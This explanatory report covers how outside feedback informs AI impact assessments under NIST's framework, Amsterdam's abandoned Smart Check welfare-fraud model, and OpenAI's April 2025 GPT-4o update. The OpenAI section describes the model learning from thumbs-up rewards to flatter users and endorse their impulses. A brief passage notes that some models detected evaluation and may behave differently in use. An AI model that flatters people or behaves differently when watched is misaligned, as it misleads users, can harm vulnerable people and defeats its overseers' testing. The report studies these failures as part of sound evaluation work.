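# How organisations use outside feedback and public incident reports to judge the impacts of AI systems

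## What organisations are asked to learn from outsiders

An AI impact assessment is an organisation's estimate of whom an AI system helps or harms, how often, and how badly. These estimates are made by developers, who build AI models and systems, and by deployers, the organisations that use a system on or for other people. For example, a bank that buys a language model and lets it answer customers is a deployer. Both start with their own tests, but they also need information from outside parties, meaning anyone not on the team that built or deployed the system, such as users, researchers, journalists, campaign groups and public bodies. The most important outside parties are affected people, meaning anyone the system has an effect on, whether or not they use it. A job applicant whose CV is ranked by a model is an affected person, and may not know that the model exists.

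In a 2020 law, the US Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to write guidance on managing the risks of AI. The resulting *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary, and organisations that adopt it can choose the parts that suit their resources. Its practical content is in the chapter *AI RMF Core* (2023), which divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, staff and culture; "map" covers the setting in which a system will work and its likely effects; "measure" covers testing and tracking; and "manage" covers the steps that reduce the risks. NIST lists numbered outcomes under each function but warns that its actions "do not constitute a checklist".

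Two of these outcomes directly concern outside information. Under MAP 5.1, an organisation documents the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", whether beneficial or harmful. It is to base these estimates on how it expects people to use the system, "past uses of AI systems in similar contexts", published incident reports, feedback from people outside the team, "or other data". Because NIST joined the list with "or", an organisation could base its whole estimate on its own forecast of use and still satisfy the wording.

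Under MAP 5.2, an organisation should have "practices and personnel" for "regular engagement with relevant AI actors" and for "integrating feedback about positive, negative, and unanticipated impacts". NIST takes the term "AI actors" from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, which defines them as "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". That definition excludes the job applicant. Elsewhere in the core chapter, NIST names "potentially impacted communities" among the outsiders to engage, and under MEASURE 1.3 assessors consult affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The organisation therefore largely decides for itself how far to listen to affected people.

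NIST also publishes a companion Playbook of suggested steps. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Fergusson, 2023), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, sorts the steps for the map function. Those for MAP 5.2 include engaging outsiders at the earliest stage of design, naming a team independent of the designers to judge benefits, harms and their likelihood, and recording what the feedback implies for the design. A related outcome, GOVERN 5.2, concerns "adjudicated feedback", which implies that somebody decides which complaints are well founded before engineers act on them.

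The 2023 wording is still the latest final version, but NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which someone alleges or finds that an AI system contributed to harm. For example, a chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website gives a parent twice the correct dose of a children's painkiller, and the child falls ill after taking it. If the pharmacist at the counter had corrected the dose, this would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but that someone stopped or that happened to end well. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done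 so, such as the chatbot confusing two strengths of the same syrup when no customer has asked about either.

Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could occur. For the pharmacy, this is smaller than the chatbot's total traffic, since a question about opening hours cannot lead to a wrong dose. Suppose customers have 200,000 conversations about doses each month. Likelihood is how often the harm occurs for a stated amount of use, so if four children fall ill in a month, the likelihood is 4 ÷ 200,000, or 2 per 100,000 dosing conversations. Magnitude is how bad the harm is and how many people it reaches, such as a night of nausea for four children or lasting liver damage for one. Recording likelihood and magnitude separately is useful because a remedy can change one without changing the other. A printed warning might halve the number of wrong doses without preventing the most serious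 ones.

An unanticipated impact is an effect, good or bad, that the organisation had not listed before the system was in use. For example, customers who were too embarrassed to ask at the counter might start asking the chatbot about treatment for addiction. The chain might also close its telephone line because the chatbot is cheaper, and some older customers might then stop asking anyone. MAP 5.1 covers only impacts the organisation has already identified, so the first assessment would contain no likelihood or magnitude for either effect. The organisation would depend on the practices and staff in MAP 5.2 to learn about them.

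People disagree about where an incident begins and ends, and the public databases that collect incidents use different criteria. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST proposed separating incidents in which an attacker compromises the security of an AI system from those in which misuse or malfunction leads to harm. A thief stealing customers' questions from the chatbot would be an example of the first category, and the wrong dose is an example of the second.

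### Why testing before release is not enough

The pharmacy could try out 2,000 dosing questions before launch. If every wrong dose makes a child ill (a simplifying assumption), wrong doses are as rare as illnesses, at 2 per 100,000. The testers should then expect 0.04 wrong doses in their sample, and they have about a 4% chance of seeing even one. After launch, the same fault makes four children ill every month. Rare harms like this show up only with far more use than an ordinary test involves.

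The calculation also favours the testers, because it assumes that they ask the same questions as parents. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what a controlled setting leaves out. A model can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer is weak evidence that it will answer correctly again. Real users approach a system in countless ways, and the stakes depend on who they are. One practitioner consulted for the paper gave the examples of children, elder care and doctors. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

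NIST published this document as AI 800-4 in March 2026. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three online workshops that the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. Federal staff attended one workshop (33 people), invited specialists from universities, civil society and industry attended another (26), and members of a NIST consortium attended the largest (157). About 200 of the experts came from outside government. Two reviewers sorted the statements into themes. The resulting catalogue covers problems that practitioners recognise, but it cannot show how common each one is. The quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. Attendees at the largest workshop described themselves as academics, deployers, outside evaluators or providers of computing power, and Rao and colleagues list no group of affected people among them.

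An organisation cannot find all the harms its AI system causes by reading conversation logs, even if it has millions of them. The pharmacy's log would contain the wrong dose, but not whether the parent gave it to the child or what happened next. Rao and colleagues cite the same limit in Clio, a tool the AI developer Anthropic uses to study conversations in aggregate. Its team acknowledges that it cannot definitively establish what users intend, and that chat data do not show the full effects on society. Reading logs more closely also reduces users' privacy. Often the developer cannot read them at all because a deployer runs the service, so it learns how people use the model only if the deployer monitors use and passes the information on.

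Organisations also share little about their failures. One attendee asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Longpre and colleagues, whose work the review covers, note that no central body receives reports. Other attendees complained that incident monitoring is "so dependent on news coverage", which makes the public record a poor guide to how often incidents happen. NIST returned to the subject in May 2026 with a workshop of more than 400 participants, but its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the sharing of incident information as an area for future work.

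Some of this silence is deliberate. Attendees told Rao and colleagues of a "lack of incentives to report incidents", and said that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Disclosure can expose a company to lawsuits, customers may refuse to pay for monitoring, and rivals are releasing products quickly. Even willing staff can be held up, and one attendee described waiting months for permission to run field studies. Attendees also raised two problems with measurement. One is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The other is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, a pharmacy chain that judges its chatbot by the number of complaints can reduce that number by hiding the complaint form.

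The finding on large-scale impacts poses the most difficulty for MAP 5.1, because no single report could contain the harms it concerns. Paeth and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, ask how an incident system can record a harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". If the chatbot nudged every customer towards slightly more painkiller than necessary, nobody would have an incident to report, yet the total harm could exceed that of the four sick children. Only a comparison across many customers would reveal it. Attendees also wanted to know how to tell whether some groups suffer a given harm more than others, which separate reports cannot establish. MAP 5.1 applies equally to benefits, which are no easier to judge. Attendees were still asking "how to define impact?", and the review found few settled ways to measure gains in well-being.

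The difficulty is greatest with open-weight models. Their developers publish the numbers needed to run the model, so people can run their own copies and no single organisation sees how the model is used. An attendee called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

### How outside information arrives

Six channels carry most of what organisations hear from outside. Each favours certain speakers.

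- Consultation means inviting people to discuss a system in meetings, interviews or panels. Those with an invitation, free time and some confidence speak, while people who do not know that the system will affect them, or who fear the organisation behind it, stay silent.
- User ratings and complaints come in through thumbs-up buttons, helplines and contact forms. Users with strong feelings speak, and the silent include users who never noticed an error, those who find reporting too burdensome or do not know that they can report, and affected people who are not users at all.
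- Surveys put the same questions to many people. Those who choose to answer speak, and the silent majority can be large: an attendee told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automatic pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.
- Flaw reports are structured accounts of undesirable behaviour in an AI system that someone outside sends to the developer. Researchers and technically skilled users speak, and people who suffered harm but cannot reproduce or describe the fault are silent.
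- Press databases, among them the AI Incident Database, gather news stories about harm from AI. Journalists and the people whose cases interest them speak, while those with common, undramatic or private harms rarely appear.
- Mandatory reports are notices that a law obliges an organisation to send to an authority. The organisation speaks, about events that it knows of and that reach the legal threshold, and the person harmed usually has no voice in the notice.

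The word "reporting" often covers both formal notices to government and looser exchanges between companies. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notification to a designated government body, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

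The channels also become available at different times. NIST intends the map function to inform "an initial go/no-go decision", which an organisation may have to make before the system has users who can rate it or complain about it. At that stage the organisation can consult people, survey the public, and study what went wrong when others used similar systems. Its first estimate of the system's impacts therefore relies on what people expect and what went wrong elsewhere, and it has to revise that estimate once its own users and affected people can describe what happened to them.

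## How Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about a fraud-detection model

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, more than a year before using it on real applicants. The city both developed and deployed the model, which affected people applying for welfare there. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam were receiving welfare at the end of 2024. The recipients' advisory body told the city to stop. The city made some of the changes the body wanted but continued, then abandoned the model in November 2023 after a live pilot.

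In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked Amsterdam for the project's code and documents and received them at once. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes this openness to the city's confidence that it had built a fair system. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing records of individual applicants, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the analysis. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, tells the story behind it.

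### How the model chose applications

An Amsterdam caseworker reads each welfare application and can send suspicious ones to the city's investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced, and payments can be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and a former fraud investigator, said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

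Missed errors also harm recipients, because people who are overpaid have to repay the money. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

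Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial sorting of applications. It used 15 data points, including previous benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that has a separate curve for each data point. Each curve converts the applicant's value into an amount that raises or lowers the risk score, and the model adds up these amounts. Anyone with the curves can therefore see how much each data point contributed. Smart Check flagged every application with a score above 0.56.

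The team trained the model on the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that the model could therefore repeat old biases. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could wrongly associate that group with fraud. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that its staff applied the label subjectively.

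### What the Participation Council advised

Dutch law requires cities to give welfare recipients an early chance to advise on welfare policy. In Amsterdam they did so through the Participation Council (*Participatieraad*), which was separate from the elected city council. The city's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015) established it with up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for recipients sitting as individuals, and most of the others were for organisations that represent recipients, including trade unions. The mayor and aldermen appointed members whom the Participation Council nominated. They had to weigh its advice but could reject it. The rules also barred the city from putting recipients at a disadvantage for having served, which protected those who criticised the office that pays their benefits.

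City employees first presented Smart Check to the members in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, the presentation covered the model's purpose, its data, an analysis of bias and its effect on how staff worked. One member, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found a group called Women on Welfare in the late 1970s. She told reporters that the members wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

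In March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Its members objected to the use of year of birth and considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor for fraud. They thought it "disproportionate" to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

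The 3% figure is close to what the city's own numbers imply. If caseworkers flag 7% of cases and more than half of the investigations find nothing, fewer than 3.5% of cases lead to a confirmed problem, and some of those are mistakes rather than fraud.

In response to the objections to the design, the city removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, reduced the number of data points, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it rejected the advice to stop, and the members then withdrew from the project, about six months after the first presentation. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that they would ever have supported it. "There was too much emotion in that group about the whole process," he said.

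The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project, but the Participation Council, which represented the people the model would score, objected to it.

### How the city tested and corrected the model

The first test results came in May 2022, two months after the advice to stop. The team had run the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

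To judge whether the model was fair, the city had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much depends on this choice. Here they are scaled to 1,000 people in each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| People flagged | 346 | 530 |
| People wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
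| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A non-Dutch person was more likely to face a needless investigation, but a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to compare wrong flags as a share of everyone in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. If groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, making a model fairer on one measure generally makes it less fair on another. The city could therefore use statistics to work out the trade-offs, but not to decide which measure to favour.

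On the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

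To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among applications that had not needed investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between non-Western nationality and problem applications. The model did not use nationality directly, but some of the 15 data points it used could be related to nationality.

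After retraining, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in its entry for *Researchworthiness* in the national Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age.

The team had not tried to remove the bias against men, and it remained after the correction. The correction also substantially increased the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch people in how often a flag was wrong. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too.

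Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also warned officials that a model that treated people with and without a migration background equally overall could still discriminate against women with a migration background, or against such women in certain postcodes. Each subdivision leaves fewer people to test the model on, so a bias against a small group is harder to detect.

### The live pilot

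The elected city council learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that councillors were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could have real consequences for the applicant.

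Under the procedure described in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation. A second employee then investigated it, and someone in another department decided on the benefit.

The accounts differ on whether caseworkers kept doing their own initial sorting of applications. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human was to review the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' sorting, so the city could no longer compare the two methods on the same applications. If so, any comparison had to use the caseworkers' earlier results.

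Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them. It was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. By the end, the model's errors fell more heavily on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors:

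| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city had missed this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

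The city's own evaluation was more favourable. Open Research Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance. Lighthouse Reports published the totals behind its analysis, so others can check them, but city staff could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results.

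Both accounts of the model's bias could be right, because the pilot was small. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 160 people. A 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, chance would produce a difference at least that large in about one pilot in five.

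Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because the threshold was too low, which is unsurprising given how many of the training cases needed investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and it shows how little an earlier test can guarantee. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred".

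The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the pilot, arguing that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. He later told councillors that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias. The elected city council agreed with his decision on 17 April 2024.

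The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers, whose own biases the city had measured, went back to sorting applications. The city promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.

### What the recipients foresaw and what the tests found

The Participation Council asked whether the city should be scoring welfare applicants at all. Bias tests could not settle that question, since a model can make as many mistakes about one group as another and still intrude too far into people's lives. The council's members also complained about the lack of democratic control, a year before the elected city council heard about the pilot.

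Other advocates warned of harms that a count of wrong flags does not measure. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, which supports recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct. Van der Vliet and others wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the constant demand for paperwork.

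The members were right to expect discrimination, but their warning was too general for the city to know which groups the model would disadvantage. Tests showed that the model initially disadvantaged non-Dutch people and men, then Dutch people and women in the pilot. The tests also gave the city figures on which groups its caseworkers treated worse under the existing process. Van der Vliet said that her group had always regarded that process as discriminatory.

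Neither the consultation nor the city's tests revealed the problem for applicants with children. The city had good reason to look for it, because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in a national scandal over childcare benefits, and resigned over it in 2021. The city could have asked the Participation Council which groups to test and which kinds of error would hurt recipients most. Members would then have influenced the definition of fairness as well as the list of data points. Affected people's views matter in practice because "such systems only work when people buy into them," according to Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who studies algorithmic fairness.

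### Whether recipients should have had a veto

People who study public consultation have long distinguished between being heard and having power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst who had worked on federal urban programmes, ranked eight kinds of participation. The lowest two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to educate or "cure" the participants. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because citizens can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. The top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens a real share in decisions.

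The Participation Council fits Arnstein's description of placation. Its members had seats, official support and the right to give unsolicited advice, but the city decided which advice to follow. They influenced which data the model used but could not stop the city from using the model.

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues made a related criticism of "participation washing", in which an organisation cites people's involvement to make a system look legitimate, although those people gained little power or benefit from taking part.

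Some evidence from Amsterdam supports that charge. One of the Participation Council's official purposes was to increase support for the way the city carried out welfare law. After the project ended, the city listed Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and credited the members with "valuable input". However, Open Research Amsterdam published the members' advice to stop and their reasons, and the members did change the design. The charge seems fairer as a criticism of how the city promoted the consultation than of the meetings themselves.

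The city holds that elected officials must decide. Open Research Amsterdam concludes that the decision was ultimately "in the hands of the city council". There are good reasons for this, since fifteen appointed members cannot speak for every recipient, let alone for future applicants and taxpayers, and voters cannot remove them.

Stopping a new system also leaves the old one in place. A veto in March 2022 would have ended the project before the first test results, and the city might never have measured its caseworkers' biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the eventual cancellation "a decision to go back to the analog process".

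But this argument only works if elected officials decide, and for most of the project the elected city council did not. Staff continued the project after the advice to stop, and councillors heard about the pilot a year later. By the time councillors agreed to end the project in April 2024, Groot Wassink had already stopped it.

The argument for a veto starts with the fact that welfare recipients are harmed by wrong flags and cannot switch to another provider. Their objections also concerned fundamental rights, which exist partly to protect people from majority decisions. Better safeguards may not win them over. *Automatically disadvantaged*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. De Koning may therefore have been right that the members would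 never have agreed, but that does not show that their objections were wrong.

Giving the Participation Council the power to delay projects would answer the main objections on both sides. Its advice to stop could then have suspended the project until the elected city council had debated it and voted. Councillors could have allowed harmless tests on past applications but withheld permission for a live pilot until they had seen the results. A standing body is well placed to use such a power because its members can deliberate and object together, unlike respondents to AI companies' surveys.

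*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) sets out five conditions under which the Dutch data protection authority would let public bodies use risk profiling without a specific law. The conditions include meaningful human involvement and checks for discrimination, but not consultation with the people profiled.

Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The city said an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, and did not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The council's successor, set up under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), has six to twelve members and can again only advise. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, which the city explains as part of its limit on terms. In October 2025 the city opened seats to people with relevant experience who are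 neither recipients nor their representatives, while aiming to keep at least six seats for those two groups (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

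## How user ratings misled OpenAI about a ChatGPT update

People who use ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, mostly give feedback alone, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, whereas Amsterdam's welfare recipients could discuss a model with each other before they advised the city on it. In April 2025 OpenAI went ahead with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because users in a trial had liked the new version. It turned out to flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days after it had reached all users.

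OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trained and checked the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds an account from inside the company, for which The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

### How ratings became part of the training

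To update ChatGPT, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of data and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

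The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They included fresher data, better use of memory (information ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations) and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

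This can happen without any change to the primary signal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on predicted user rating, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

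Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers from the postmortem that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' clicks, and that this reward was too easy to maximise. He argues that reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to increase. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, a user who has described their own business plan is not a neutral judge of a reply that praises it.

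OpenAI was already training on other kinds of user feedback, an internal shift described in the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. According to the report, early versions that relied heavily on this method improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. One person who worked on the model said the increase in daily use was "like a 'wow' bump".

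### The checks before the launch

OpenAI put each update through four kinds of check.

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. In-house experts also talked to the model to judge whether its behaviour felt right, a step staff called "vibe checks".

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. It tested for faults such as deception too, but used those tests mostly to track progress rather than to stop a release. It also checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

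The last check was an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI compared the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in any of the checks it used to decide on the launch, although its Model Spec included a instruction for models to avoid it. Its rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, an essay by a former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, blames the episode on the fact that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests".

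Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update. The few that scored best on intelligence and safety went into the A/B test, where a version known internally as HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it prolonged conversations too readily and validated users in exaggerated language.

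| Evidence before the launch | Result | Favoured launching? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including on behaviour | Yes |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates | Yes, but sycophancy was not among the tests |
| Ratings and comparisons in the A/B test | Users preferred HH | Yes |
| Daily use in the A/B test | Users were more likely to return | Yes |
| Expert testers | HH felt off | No |

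The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never led to a formal objection. Either way, OpenAI knew that some of its experts had doubts but launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users". It later called this the wrong decision.

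Lambert finds the choice understandable, because AI researchers make progress by improving measurable scores and are reluctant to overrule them on a feeling. But the favourable user ratings were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks and then judged it partly by counting them. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the trial, so the trial did not independently check the training.

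### The emails that reached the company in March

Some users had already given OpenAI a more informative warning. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

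The people who sent these emails were pleased with ChatGPT and would probably have clicked thumbs-up if they had rated the same conversations. The emails were useful because a human reader could see that something was wrong with what the writers were praising. Because the emails were about versions older than HH, OpenAI could not have used them to predict how the April update would behave, but they did show that enthusiasm for ChatGPT could be a bad sign.

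OpenAI could not tell how common such conversations were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not psychological distress, and the company had not yet produced the estimates of suicide-related conversations that it later published.

OpenAI did have some evidence about heavy use. In autumn 2024 it had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Even so, the finding makes it hard to treat a rise in daily visits as proof that users are benefiting.

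### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Altman said it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Fortune described a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful".

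OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a user's message, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first public explanation, attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. By then 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

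The public noticed the problem within two days, although the trial had not revealed it. One likely reason is that people could compare screenshots, whereas participants in an A/B test each see only their own answers. A person who is told that their idea is brilliant may believe it until they see ChatGPT give the same praise to a proposal for a soggy cereal café.

The rollback removed only part of the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Altman said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. Returning to an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Journalists collected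 these cases individually, so the cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot, or how much the flattery contributed.

### Why an average rating can miss a rare harm

In a hypothetical trial, OpenAI gives 10,000 users a new version of ChatGPT and another 10,000 the old one, and each user rates one answer. The old version gets a thumbs-up from 80% of its users. The new one is more flattering and gets a thumbs-up from 82% of the users it does not harm. It harms one user in a thousand, or 10 in this trial, for example by encouraging them to stop taking a medicine they need.

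If all 10 harmed users click thumbs-down, the new version's approval falls from 82% to 81.92%, and it still easily beats the old version. With 10,000 ratings, chance typically moves the result by about 0.4 percentage points, nearly five times that drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop this small at the usual 5% significance level, OpenAI would need about 3.4 million users in each group.

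If the 10 people like the answer that harms them, approval rises to 82.02%. A larger trial would then only measure more precisely how much people liked the new version. At the same rate, a launch to 500 million weekly users would harm 500,000 people.

Looking for the harm itself works much better. If reviewers knew what to look for and could recognise it, reading the conversations of 3,000 randomly chosen users would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

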